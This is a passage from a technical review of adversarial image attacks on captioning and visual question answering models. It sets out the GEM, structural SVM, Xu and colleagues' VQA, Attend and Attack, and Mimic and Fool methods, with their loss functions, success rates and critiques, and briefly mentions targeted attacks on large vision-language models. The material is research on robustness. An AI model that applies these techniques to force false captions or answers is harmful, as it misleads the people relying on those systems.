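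$$\ln P(S_O \mid I+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{S_H} q(S_H)\,\ln \frac{P(S_O, S_H \mid I+\delta)}{q(S_H)}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average over complete captions, and the attack can compute the probability of a complete caption in the usual way. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the true distribution of the free words given the fixed ones. GEM alternates between two steps, up to 50 times:

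1. In the E-step, it keeps the image as it is and updates $q$, to bring the two sides closer together.
2. In the M-step, it keeps $q$ as it is and changes the pixels with Adam, to raise the right-hand side minus the penalty on the size of the change.

The average would still have $10^{12}$ terms if $q$ covered the whole vocabulary. But most words have almost no probability at each gap, so Xu, Wu and colleagues keep only the three most likely words for each, which leaves $3^3 = 27$ captions for three gaps.

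The number of combinations still triples with each additional gap. Free words after the last fixed word can be ignored when computing the probability of the target, because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to one. In the tests where almost every word was free, GPU memory limited the fixed words to positions 2 to 7, so there are at most five gaps before the last fixed word, or 243 combinations.

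### A worked example with one free word

Suppose the captioner is certain to begin with "a", and has these probabilities for the next two words of "a ___ sleeping":

| Word in the gap | Its probability | Probability of "sleeping" after it | Probability of the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| man | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The three captions have a total probability of 0.173. The other words together have a probability of 0.05 in the gap, so leaving them out loses at most 0.05.

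An exact E-step would weight each word by its caption's share of the total: 0.29 for "dog", 0.69 for "cat" and 0.02 for "man". "Cat" gets the most weight because "sleeping" so often follows it. But the update that Xu, Wu and colleagues published uses only the words before the gap. Its weights are the captioner's own predictions of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15.

This affects how the M-step changes the image. The gradient on the logit of "sleeping" is the weight of the preceding word times one minus the current probability of "sleeping". With the printed weights, the gradient is 0.45 after "dog" and 0.18 after "cat". With the exact weights, it would be 0.26 after "dog" and 0.42 after "cat". The inequality holds for any $q$, so the shortcut still gives a valid lower bound, though a looser one. The shortcut may even help in practice, because a captioner that always picks the likeliest next word would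 currently write "dog", so "sleeping" has to be the likeliest word after "dog".

The example also points to a weakness in GEM's objective. GEM raises the total probability of all the captions that fit the target, but the captioner outputs only one. With many gaps, the total can be spread over so many captions that a single caption with the wrong words is still more probable than any of them.

The second method, a structural support vector machine (SVM), compares individual captions because it uses the earlier-mentioned margin between whole sentences. The attack fills the gap from left to right with the most likely word, which gives "a dog sleeping". It misses the better caption "a cat sleeping" because the search chooses "dog" before scoring what follows.

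Next, the attack builds a rival caption word by word. At the fixed positions, any word that breaks the target gets a bonus of 1 on its log-probability. If "running" has a probability of 0.60 after "a dog", the rival is "a dog running". The attack then changes the pixels to lower

$$\ln P(\text{rival}) - \ln P(\text{target}) + \lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The difference between the two logarithms starts at $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.05 \approx 1.79$. "Running" remains the rival until "sleeping" is about 2.7 times as likely as "running", because a gap of 1 in log-probability is a factor of $e$. After that, the search for a rival returns the target itself, so the first two terms cancel and only the penalty on the change remains. The bonus serves the same purpose as the cut-off $\kappa$ in the margin loss.

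The structural SVM is also faster. For a whole caption on Show-Attend-and-Tell, it took 28 seconds per image and GEM took 95.

### How often partial captions worked

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested both methods on Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, the captioner trained with reinforcement learning. For each of the 5,000 pairs of image and target caption, they made six partial captions. Three left one, two or three random words free, and the other three fixed only one, two or three words and left the rest free. The opening word, usually "a", always stayed fixed. An attack succeeded only if every fixed word appeared at its exact position.

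| Captioner and method | Whole caption | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free | 1 fixed | 2 fixed | 3 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM | 99.26% | 91.54% | 75.90% | 56.04% | 89.08% | 86.20% | 89.20% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, SVM | 98.06% | 91.26% | 84.66% | 75.26% | 85.00% | 73.10% | 70.80% |
| SCST, GEM | 99.20% | 91.68% | 74.38% | 51.78% | 63.44% | 63.72% | 78.38% |
| SCST, SVM | 98.04% | 91.60% | 85.76% | 75.98% | 56.90% | 70.66% | 82.94% |
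| Show-and-Tell, GEM | 44.04% | 50.34% | 40.94% | 34.08% | 46.06% | 42.48% | 49.62% |
| Show-and-Tell, SVM | 49.24% | 58.08% | 46.34% | 39.78% | 28.70% | 21.18% | 22.70% |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM falls from 99.26% for whole captions to 56.04% with three free words, and the SVM falls from 98.06% to 75.26%. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty each free word adds. Changing a free word changes the decoder's input for every fixed word after it.

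But a partial caption is an easier target than a whole one. Every partial caption came from one of the whole captions, so an image that produces the whole caption also satisfies its partial versions. GEM had already found such an image in 99.26% of cases. It even made larger changes when three words were free, with a mean L2 size of 4.86 (for pixels between 0 and 1) compared with 4.28 for whole captions. The drop therefore reflects the limits of the two search methods and is little evidence of how well the captioner resists attack. An attacker could avoid the drop by filling the gaps with plausible words and forcing the whole sentence.

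Leaving most of the sentence free reduced distortion somewhat. With only one word fixed besides the opening one, GEM's mean distortion on Show-Attend-and-Tell was 3.03, and it succeeded 89.08% of the time.

Neither method is clearly better. The SVM does much better when two or three words are free, perhaps because it compares single captions and the captioner outputs a single caption. GEM does better on Show-Attend-and-Tell when only a few words are fixed. The results also depend heavily on $\lambda$, which is 0.1 in the table. When Xu, Wu and colleagues raised it to 1 for GEM's whole-caption attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the mean change shrank from 4.28 to 1.69 and success fell only to 94.02%. At $\lambda = 10$, success was 41.26%.

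An attack can count as a success even when the caption makes no sense. For a photograph of a double-decker bus, Xu, Wu and colleagues set the target "A bird is ___ over a ___ of water", and the captioner produced "A bird is sitting over a truck of water". The word "truck" presumably comes from the bus in the photograph. When they fixed only "is holding", the captioner produced "A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite" for a photograph of an aeroplane.

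### Why Show-and-Tell was harder, and later words too

GEM forced the whole caption in over 99% of cases on Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, but in only 44.04% on Show-and-Tell. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each decoder receives the image. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST use image features at every word, so the gradient from any fixed word has a direct path back to the pixels. Show-and-Tell uses them only once, so the gradient from the seventh word has to pass back through all the earlier steps of the RNN, which weakens its influence on the pixels.

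If this is right, later words should be harder to force on Show-and-Tell. Success did fall from each position to the next over the first seven words, with both methods, for whole captions and for targets with a single fixed word.

A simpler reason for the later failures, which could apply to any captioner, is that an early mistake can spoil the words after it. One extra adjective near the beginning also shifts the rest of the sentence by a place, so the scoring counts all the shifted words as wrong, even if they are in the right order.

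The comparison between captioners doesn't cleanly test the explanation either, because Show-and-Tell used Inception-v3 as its encoder and the other two used ResNet-101. The particular trained copy matters too, since GEM, the likelihood method, did much better on a different copy of Show-and-Tell in the earlier comparison with Show-and-Fool. Supplying the image only once may make the search harder, but Show-and-Fool's high success rate shows that it doesn't protect the captioner.

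### Passive sentences and relative clauses

To test unfamiliar grammar, Xu, Wu and colleagues used GEM with four target captions, two in the passive voice and two with relative clauses. The individual captions show how the attacks failed.

Show-Attend-and-Tell produced both passive sentences exactly, including "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog". SCST kept the subject but switched to the active voice, producing "A bike is driving down a street with a dog". For a target in which a boy plays with a frisbee, SCST generated "A frisbee is playing with a frisbee on the beach". Show-and-Tell also lost the target's subject, generating a caption about a dog riding a horse instead of one about the bike.

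The attacks whose target sentences contained relative clauses all failed, but some came close. When the target described a frisbee "which is orange", Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST wrote almost the whole sentence but left out that clause.

The passive sentences suggest that a captioner can produce constructions it would rarely use without an attack. They also suggest that the decoder's learned word patterns limit what an attacker can force through the image. After "a bike is", SCST seems to have favored an active verb regardless of the image.

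The failures don't prove a firm limit, though. "Playing with a frisbee which is orange on the beach" is clumsy English that few people would write. There may also be a suitable image that this search didn't find.

In another test, Xu, Wu and colleagues only lowered the probability of the original caption. For a photograph of a tennis player, the model then produced "A girl" followed by "green" many times over. They took this as a sign that captioners have not learned grammar very well. But an attack that only pushes the model away from one sentence does not steer it toward another grammatical one, so the result may reflect the attack's objective more than the captioner.

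### Removing or replacing one word

Some attackers might want to hide something in an image while keeping the rest of the caption accurate. *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) introduced a method for this called Show, Mask, and Tell. It trains a network to generate the noise, using a loss with separate terms for removing the chosen words, keeping the rest of the caption accurate, and filtering the noise. On two captioners, it removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, and the captions stayed 97.3% and 97.4% accurate about the remaining content. Removal gives the attacker more freedom than a keyword attack, because any caption without the word will do. The hard part is protecting the rest of the caption, which Show-and-Fool's keyword loss doesn't try to do.

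In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) changed only the second word of a caption, to "dog" or "bird". This is a whole-caption target that differs from the original caption by one word. Their loss is the ordinary log-probability summed over the positions.

Bhattad and colleagues changed images in two unusual ways. One attack recolours the photograph with a pretrained network that takes a black-and-white version and a set of colour hints. The attack adjusts the hints until the caption changes. The network has learned to keep colours smooth within an object, so the result can look natural even when its colours are very different from the original's. The other attack adds texture from a real photograph of the target class, such as a dog. They called their captioning test a proof of concept, and showed successful examples on a captioner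 with a convolutional decoder but gave no success rate.

More recently, researchers have sought the same kind of precision in attacks on multimodal language models. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-4 gives the attacker's answer about one detail, such as the colour of a person's coat, but still correctly answers an unrelated question about the picture.

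The recolouring and texture attacks have no L2 or L-infinity budget, and such budgets can be a poor measure of what people notice. Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers pairs of original and altered photographs for three seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. Workers who could not tell them apart would choose the altered one half the time. The workers chose recoloured images 47.3% of the time, although the largest change to a single value averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose images with ordinary pixel noise 33.2% of the time, although the maximum change was smaller, at 0.35. These images came from attacks on classifiers, so the study doesn't show how natural the altered images in the captioning test looked.

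## White-box experiments that force an answer to a question

A VQA model answers in one step by picking an entry from a fixed list, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with word order, teacher forcing or beam search. The target is a question paired with a wrong answer, such as "What room is this?" and "bathroom", and the attacker changes only the photograph. Xu and colleagues presented their attack at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018 and tested it on MCB, which uses the same network for every question, and N2NMN, which assembles a new network for each one.

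### What the attack minimizes

At each step, the attack runs the model on the current image and notes its current answer, $y^p$. It then changes the pixels to lower

$$\xi = \underbrace{-\log p(y^t)}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\mathbf{1}(y^p \neq y^t)\,\big(\log K + \log p(y^p)\big)}_{\text{rival}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\max\big(0,\; d(x^\star, x) - B + \epsilon\big)}_{\text{distance}}$$

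Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $K$ is the number of answers on the list, usually 3,000.

The target term falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely. The rival term falls as the model's current wrong answer becomes less likely, and it switches off once the model gives the target answer. The distance term is zero until the root-mean-square change exceeds $B - \epsilon$, then rises. With a budget $B$ of 20 steps out of 255 and a slack $\epsilon$ of 2, that threshold is 18.

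The constant $\log K$ does not affect the gradient. It keeps the rival term from going below zero, which the proof about the budget needs. The first of the paper's two theorems is that $\log p(y^p)$ is never lower than $-\log K$. This holds because the most likely of $K$ answers must have a probability of at least $1/K$, or the probabilities would add up to less than one.

The attack starts by adding random noise between −20 and 20 to every pixel value. It then runs Adam for at least 50 and at most 1,000 steps, stopping once the model gives the target answer. Xu and colleagues repeated this from several random starts and kept the best image.

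### How much of this is new

Xu and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_1$ to 1. While the model still gives a wrong answer, the target and rival terms then add up to

$$-\log p(y^t) + \log p(y^p) + \log K = Z_{y^p} - Z_{y^t} + \log K$$

where $Z$ is a logit. The normalizer cancels, as it did in the margin loss for captions. If "baseball" has a logit of 7 and the target "tennis" has 4, the sum is 3 plus a constant of about 8. Since $y^p$ is the highest-scoring answer, this is Carlini and Wagner's margin with a constant added, and it has the same gradient. The paper acknowledges the equivalence.

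Once the target is the most probable answer, Carlini and Wagner's attack shrinks the perturbation, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes as the benefit of the margin loss. Xu and colleagues removed this behaviour, so their attack keeps raising the target's probability and does not shrink a perturbation that is already within the budget. This makes sense if the attacker only needs to stay within the budget.

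The extra confidence comes mostly from the 50-step minimum. An image that first works at step 30 gets about 20 more steps of improvement, while one that first works at step 400 gets none.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to the same models. They used a fixed distance weight of 0.1, chosen by grid search, whereas the original attack searches for a separate weight for each image. The printed formula for this baseline subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, which would make the margin term always zero. This must be a misprint, because the baseline succeeded more than 90% of the time.

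### Why the image should stay within the budget

The second theorem gives a condition under which the image that minimizes $\xi$ is certain to be within the budget. If $p_0(y^t)$ is the target's probability on the original photograph, the condition is

$$\lambda_2\,\epsilon > -\log p_0(y^t) + \lambda_1 \log K$$

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the image with the lowest $\xi$ is outside the budget, so that its distance from the photograph is more than $B$. Its distance term is then greater than $\lambda_2\epsilon$. The other terms can't be negative, so $\xi$ is greater than $\lambda_2\epsilon$ too.
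2. The original photograph has a distance of zero and pays no distance penalty. Its rival term is at most $\lambda_1 \log K$, so its $\xi$ is at most $-\log p_0(y^t) + \lambda_1 \log K$.
3. By the condition, this is less than $\lambda_2\epsilon$. The unchanged photograph therefore has a lower $\xi$ than the supposedly best image, which is impossible.

In the experiments, $\lambda_2$ was 10 and $\epsilon$ was 2, so the left-hand side is 20. The logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so the condition holds if the starting loss, $-\log p_0(y^t)$, is below about 12, meaning a starting probability above roughly 6 in a million. A plausible wrong answer will usually meet this condition, but an absurd one may not. If it doesn't, the attack could still stay within the budget, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 20 would extend the guarantee to starting losses of about 32.

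The theorem is about the best possible image, which Adam may not find. After the first 50 steps, the printed algorithm also stops as soon as the answer is right, without checking the distance. The measured distance, which averaged below 10, is better evidence than the theorem. That average is still a little puzzling, because uniform noise between −20 and 20 already has a root-mean-square size of about 11.5, and nothing in the objective shrinks a change of that size. Clipping pixels to their legal range would remove some of the noise, but nothing else in the algorithm explains the lower average.

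### Results with answers that suit the question

In their smallest test, Xu and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random and replaced any for which they could not find a question that both models answered correctly. They chose each question by hand, along with a wrong answer that made sense for it as the target. Both their attack and the baseline made both models give the target answer in all 100 cases. With their attack, the target answer's probability was almost always above 0.7.

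The larger test combined 6,000 question-answer pairs with five photographs, making 30,000 attempts on each model. Half the pairs used the 1,000 most common questions, each with its three most common answers, and the other half used the 1,000 rarest questions, each with its three rarest answers. Xu and colleagues left out answers that occurred fewer than three times because many were typing errors, such as "kitten" for "kitchen". Many of the questions had nothing to do with the photographs.

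| Model | Attack | Lowest of five images | Highest of five images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | Xu and colleagues | 94.67% | 95.15% | 94.92% |
| MCB | Carlini and Wagner's, adapted | 94.10% | 94.78% | 94.39% |
| N2NMN | Xu and colleagues | 94.25% | 96.15% | 95.26% |
| N2NMN | Carlini and Wagner's, adapted | 93.78% | 95.37% | 94.61% |

Xu and colleagues wrote that their attack "significantly outperforms" earlier ones, but its success rate is only about half a percentage point higher. It shows a clearer gain in the probability of the target answer, which is not surprising because the baseline stops raising that probability once the target answer barely ranks first, and then shrinks the perturbation. A positive cut-off would have raised the probability for the baseline too.

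Xu and colleagues also concluded that N2NMN was somewhat more robust than MCB because the attacks produced lower target probabilities on it, even though they succeeded slightly more often. Assembling a network for each question gave N2NMN little protection when the target answer was plausible. Many of the altered images transfer between the two models, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their shared pretrained image features.

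The success rates barely changed from one photograph to another, so Xu and colleagues ran a third test with 5,000 photographs and only ten question-answer pairs. On each model, nine pairs succeeded with every photograph and the tenth failed with every one. For MCB, the failing pair was a question about why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, with the target answer "playing wii". For N2NMN, it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target answer "japan". Each of these two pairs succeeded on the other model.

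If success depends almost entirely on the question and answer, the large samples provide less evidence than their size suggests. The 50,000 attempts in this test would be closer to ten experiments repeated many times, and the 30,000 attempts would amount to roughly 6,000 separate tests, with about 300 failures.

In some of those failures, the model's answer was close to the target. Both models answered "left" for all five photographs when the target was "to left", and N2NMN answered "military" for one photograph when the target was "navy".

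### What happened to the attention maps

Xu and colleagues compared the attention maps of MCB and N2NMN before and after the attack for three photographs. In one, both models attended to a stop sign before the attack. Afterwards they attended to a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign, perhaps because street signs and one-way signs are both long metal rectangles. In another, the attention moved from rail tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus.

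It is tempting to conclude that the attack works by making the model look in the wrong place. But an answer depends on what the model finds in a region as well as on where it looks. In a simplified model, the answer comes from the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i a_i$, where $a_i$ holds the features of region $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. A perturbation changes both, and the sum changes by

$$\sum_i \Delta\alpha_i\, a_i + \sum_i (\alpha_i + \Delta\alpha_i)\,\Delta a_i$$

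The first sum is the effect of moving the attention over unchanged features, and the second is the effect of changing the features. An attention map shows only $\Delta\alpha_i$. The changed features could be enough to produce the wrong answer, with the shift in attention as a side effect. To test this, researchers could run the model on the altered image with the original image's attention weights, and on the original image with the altered image's weights. Three chosen examples also can't show how often attention moves in successful attacks.

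*Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) trains a network that uses a VQA model's attention-weighted image features to generate noise for the whole picture in one pass. The loss rewards wrong answers and penalizes large noise. The survey *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024) discusses this attack alongside the one by Xu and colleagues, but *Attend and Attack* is untargeted.

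On the VQA model Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, the attack cut accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%. Accuracy on colour questions fell from 62.3% to 12.8%. On yes-or-no questions it fell from 66.8% to 37.0%, which is worse than guessing. An untargeted attack on a yes-or-no question is nearly a targeted one, because only one wrong answer is plausible. Accuracy on counting questions barely changed, from 31.7% to 30.9%. A simpler method, which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, reduced it to 24.3%.

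The comparison with other attacks is less convincing. Sharma and colleagues report that their own attack lowered accuracy by 27.7 points, and their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack by only 12.1. An attack that optimizes each image separately with full gradients should normally do at least as well as a network that produces the noise in one pass, so the baseline was probably poorly tuned. It also used a cross-entropy loss instead of the margin loss.

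*Attend and Attack* scores attacks by dividing the relative loss of accuracy by the mean squared noise. Its own attack scores 94.58, and the others score less than 1. But the score can reward attacks that hardly work, because halving the size of the noise quadruples the score for the same loss of accuracy. The noise levels are also hard to interpret. The simple gradient attacks supposedly had a mean squared noise of about 0.68, which would ruin almost any photograph on the paper's pixel scale of 0 to 1.

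The evidence about attention comes from one photograph and the question "what is in the top right corner?", for which the correct answer was "tree". The model still answered "tree" under the attacks that left the attention map in place, but gave answers such as "pole", "chips" and "coca-cola" under those that moved it. This fits the idea that attention matters, but the stronger attacks may simply have changed everything more, including the attention map.

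The later paper *Induced Attention Invariance* (Sharma, Kalra and Morency, 2019) came closer to an intervention by training three VQA models with an extra penalty on how quickly the attention scores change with the pixels. With the penalty, the average share of accuracy lost to three untargeted gradient attacks fell from 28.0% to 12.1% on one model, from 24.9% to 11.8% on the second and from 18.2% to 8.4% on the third. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than one point.

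Stabilizing the attention clearly helped against these attacks, but this doesn't prove that attention was the cause, because the penalty can also stabilize the image features from which the model computes its attention. A few gradient steps are also easier to resist than a long targeted search such as the one Xu and colleagues ran.

### Answers that don't suit the question

The targets so far made some sense as answers. Xu and colleagues also tested targets that didn't, using 100 questions of five types, which began with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" and "Where". They gave each question a target from another type, so a "How many" question might have the target "silver". With five photographs for each question, the attack succeeded in only 7.8% of attempts on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. The adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly worse, with 6.8% and 3.8%.

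In one example, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". After the attack, MCB's top answers were "yes", "middle" and "on wall", each with a probability of about 4%. The attack had pushed the model away from naming an animal but hadn't made it produce "partly". Xu and colleagues contrasted this with earlier reports that attacks on image classifiers could produce any label from any image.

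They attributed the failures to the language prior, the tendency of a VQA model to give answers that suit the question whatever the image shows. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had already measured this tendency in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016), using 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 40% of the questions, MCB gave the same answer for at least half the images. In a separate test, they gave MCB only part of each question, and half the question was enough for it to reach its final answer in 45% of cases.

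Relying on the question in this way is a reasonable way to score well on the standard test, where the same answers tend to be right again, but it works badly when the usual answers change. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced versions of the VQA data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Every existing model it tested lost a lot of accuracy, including one built from modules like N2NMN's. MCB scored 34.39% on the first of these versions, according to *AdaVQA* (2021), compared with about 60% in the ordinary validation test that Agrawal and colleagues ran.

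Xu and colleagues looked for a direct link between the prior and their attack. They asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 photographs and counted how often each answer came up. Then they tried to force each of those answers on a single photograph. They could force every answer that a model had given at least once, usually with a probability above 0.1, and more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, which sometimes named something in the picture that had nothing to do with sport. This fits N2NMN's lower success rate with unsuitable targets.

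However, the test covers only one question and one starting photograph. The published plots also leave out the answers that a model never gave, so they don't show whether those answers would have failed. That evidence comes from the test with mismatched types.

### Robustness, or a limit on what the model can say

A low success rate may mean that the model can give the target answer for some image, but not for any image close to the attacker's photograph, which is robustness in the usual sense. It may also mean that no image would make the model give that answer to that question, in which case a larger budget would not help.

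A toy model shows how the second case can arise. Suppose that, for a question about an animal, the image affects the scores only through a number $v$ between −1 and 1. The logit is $3v$ for "dog", $-3v$ for "cat" and always −2 for "partly". One of the animals always has a logit of at least zero, so "partly" can never be the top answer. At $v = 1$, the model is nearly certain of "dog", and "partly" has a probability of 0.7%. At $v = 0$, the two animals tie, and "partly" reaches its highest probability, 6.3%, and its smallest margin below the top answers. An attack would therefore move the image to the point where the model is least certain and get stuck there.

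MCB's response in the "partly" example looks much like this, since the attack left it with nearly flat probabilities and no clear answer. The pairs that failed from all 5,000 photographs also suggest a limit in the model, because robustness around one photograph would not explain failure from every starting point. But the images within budget of those photographs are a tiny part of all possible images. A better test would remove the budget and search from many kinds of starting image, including pure noise.

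In either case, the language prior is a weak defence. Someone who wants to mislead a user would normally choose a believable wrong answer, and the attack forced all 100 of the hand-picked ones. The prior mainly blocks answers that a user would notice as absurd. It also depends on the model choosing from a fixed list of answers and tending to match them to question types, so it is a poor guide to newer models that write free text.

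The limit also varies between VQA models. Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*, ran a targeted attack that changes only the background pixels. They tested N2NMN and the MAC network on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The attack succeeded every time on both models when the target answer was the same type as the original, but when the type differed, it succeeded 22.3% of the time on N2NMN and 73.9% on MAC.

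Chaturvedi's thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (2022), concludes that such systems "can be easily fooled" into answers of either kind. That is a fair description of MAC but too strong for N2NMN, although N2NMN sometimes gives absurd answers too. In an example from the supplementary material for *Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise*, N2NMN's answer to "How many people are in the photo?" is "brown" after the image is altered.

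## Experiments that attack only the image encoder

The attacks described so far need access to both the encoder and the decoder. It is more realistic to assume that an attacker has only the encoder, because many captioning and VQA models use one of a few public CNNs as their encoder, even if the rest of the model is private.

### Why fooling the classifier is not enough

These CNNs began as image classifiers, so the simplest approach is to attack the classifier and hope that the captioner makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues tried this with 800 photographs that Inception-v3, the CNN in their captioner, classified correctly. They picked a random wrong label as the target for each photograph, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that favours the target label. Both attacks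 made the classifier give the target label every time.

Chen and colleagues then ran Show-and-Tell on the altered images. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or from the broader categories up to five levels above it. If the target was "broccoli", the word "food" was enough. Even by this lenient test, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in only 22.4% of cases and the gradient sign attack in 34.5%. Both also used larger perturbations than Show-and-Fool, with mean L2 sizes of 2.87 and 15.60, compared with 2.21 when Show-and-Fool forced a whole caption word for word.

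The explanation lies in the classifier's last layer. Inception-v3 condenses a photograph into 2,048 features, $v$, and the last layer computes each label's logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. The lead of a target label $t$ over another label $s$ is therefore

$$Z_t - Z_s = (w_t - w_s)\cdot v + b_t - b_s$$

where $w$ holds a label's weights and $b$ is its constant. This lead depends on the features along a single direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. To beat all 999 other labels, an attack has to control at most 999 directions, which is fewer than half.

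The captioner's decoder takes as input the features from before the classification layer, not the logits. In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) therefore expected attacks on the label to work badly. The decoder has learned to produce "dog" from features like those of dog photographs, but an attacked photograph of a cake can get the label "dog" while most of its features stay close to those of a cake.

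Fine-tuning probably made the attacks even less effective against the captioner. Training for captioning had changed the weights of Show-and-Tell's CNN, so the captioner's encoder was probably no longer identical to the classifier that the attacks had fooled.

Sabour and colleagues had already introduced a method that targets a classifier's features directly in 2015. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) calls it a "feature adversary", as opposed to a "label adversary". The attacker picks a target image and changes another image, within an L-infinity limit, until both have nearly the same features at a chosen layer of the network. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues also converted the altered images' features back into pictures, which resembled the target images.

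### Mimic and Fool

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, applied feature matching to captioning and VQA. Write $\phi$ for the encoder, $d$ for the number of features and $x_{\text{target}}$ for the image to imitate. Their attack looks for an image $x^\star$ that solves

$$\min_{x^\star}\; \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|\phi(x^\star) - \phi(x_{\text{target}})\big\|_2^2$$

The formula contains no caption, question or answer. If the two sets of features were identical, any deterministic decoder would treat the two images alike. In practice the features are only close, so the decoder may still choose a different word where two words have similar scores.

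Chaturvedi and Garain's attack is a targeted attack in which the attacker specifies the target with a picture instead of words. It changes a starting image so that the model treats it like the target image. For example, if the attack changes a photograph of a tray of food to imitate a photograph of a cat on a bed, the captioner describes the tray of food as a cat on a bed. Chaturvedi and Garain describe the goal as making the model give the same output for two different images, and they contrast this with ordinary attacks, which change the output. But their attack also changes the output for the starting image.

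An attacker who specifies the target with a picture needs an image that already produces the wanted output, and has to guess the exact wording of that output without access to the decoder. The attacker therefore cannot target captions that the model would not write for any available photograph, such as an instruction to the reader.

The experiments used 1,000 MSCOCO validation images as targets and three models with different encoders: Inception-v3 for Show-and-Tell, VGG16 for Show-Attend-and-Tell and ResNet-152 for N2NMN. An attack succeeded only if the model produced exactly the same caption or answer for the adversarial image as for the target image.

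The basic version starts from a blank image and puts no limit on the added noise. The result looks like noise to a person, so it could still be useful against an automatic system but wouldn't mislead anyone about a particular photograph. Chaturvedi and Garain checked that the attack had not simply reproduced the target image. Average structural similarity to the target, which is 1 for identical images, was below 0.001 for all three models.

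The second version, One Image Many Outputs, starts from the real photograph of a tray of food. It takes fewer and smaller optimization steps so that the photograph stays recognizable. For comparison, Chaturvedi and Garain ran white-box attacks starting from the same photograph. The noise columns give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a higher number means less noise.

| Model | Blank start | Tray of food | White-box attack | PSNR, tray of food | PSNR, white-box |
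|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | 74.0% | 56.9% | 95.1% (Show-and-Fool) | 23.8 | 52.5 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 81.0% | 50.3% | 82.1% (structural SVM) | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| N2NMN | 87.1% | 72.8% | 100.0% (Xu and colleagues' attack) | 27.6 | 33.8 |

The success rates on the captioners are high, given that the attack never uses the decoder and one wrong word counts as a failure. Many of the failed captions were also close to the target. But all 1,000 attempts in the second column start from the same photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how much success depends on the starting image.

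The VQA rates leave out questions that N2NMN answered the same way for the starting image and the target, since counting them would have credited the attack with answers the model gave anyway. Such matches were common because of the language prior. Of 5,208 image-question pairs, N2NMN gave the same answer for the blank image as for the real photograph in 1,707, almost a third. The number was 1,713 for the tray of food.

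### The price in noise and the saving in time

PSNR is a logarithmic scale. A PSNR of 23.8 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 16.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 52.5 decibels corresponds to about 0.6. One Image Many Outputs therefore made changes about 27 times as large as Show-and-Fool's on the same captioner.

Some of this extra noise is inherent to feature matching, which aims at one particular set of features even though many others would make the decoder write the same caption. A white-box attack can use whichever set needs the smallest change to the pixels. Chaturvedi and Garain add that a white-box attack can stop as soon as the decoder produces the target output, while an attacker without access to the decoder can't tell when that happens.

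But their objective also doesn't penalize the size of the change. Only the number and size of the steps limit it, so the factor of 27 probably overstates the change that feature matching requires.

In return, the attacker has to attack each image only once, whatever the question. One Image Many Outputs took 36.5 seconds per image on N2NMN. Xu and colleagues' VQA attack needs a new run for every question, at 8.77 seconds each, or about 46 seconds per image at this data's average of 5.2 questions. The time saved is modest but grows with the number of questions.

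A more important advantage is that one altered image can work for questions the attacker didn't foresee. In one example, an altered image made N2NMN give the target photograph's answers to three questions, about the number of hands, the type of place and whether the photo was recent.

The attack depends on having the target model's encoder. Images made for one captioner mostly failed on the other, which had a different encoder. Success also dropped when Chaturvedi and Garain used an encoder's public weights instead of the fine-tuned ones. N2NMN's encoder hadn't been fine-tuned, so an attacker could have downloaded everything needed.

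### A network that loses no information

Chaturvedi and Garain say the attack works because CNNs discard information. If many images have the same features, an attacker can search for one that suits the attack. An encoder that discards nothing might prevent this, so they tested i-RevNet, an invertible network that gives every image its own features, from which one can recover the image exactly.

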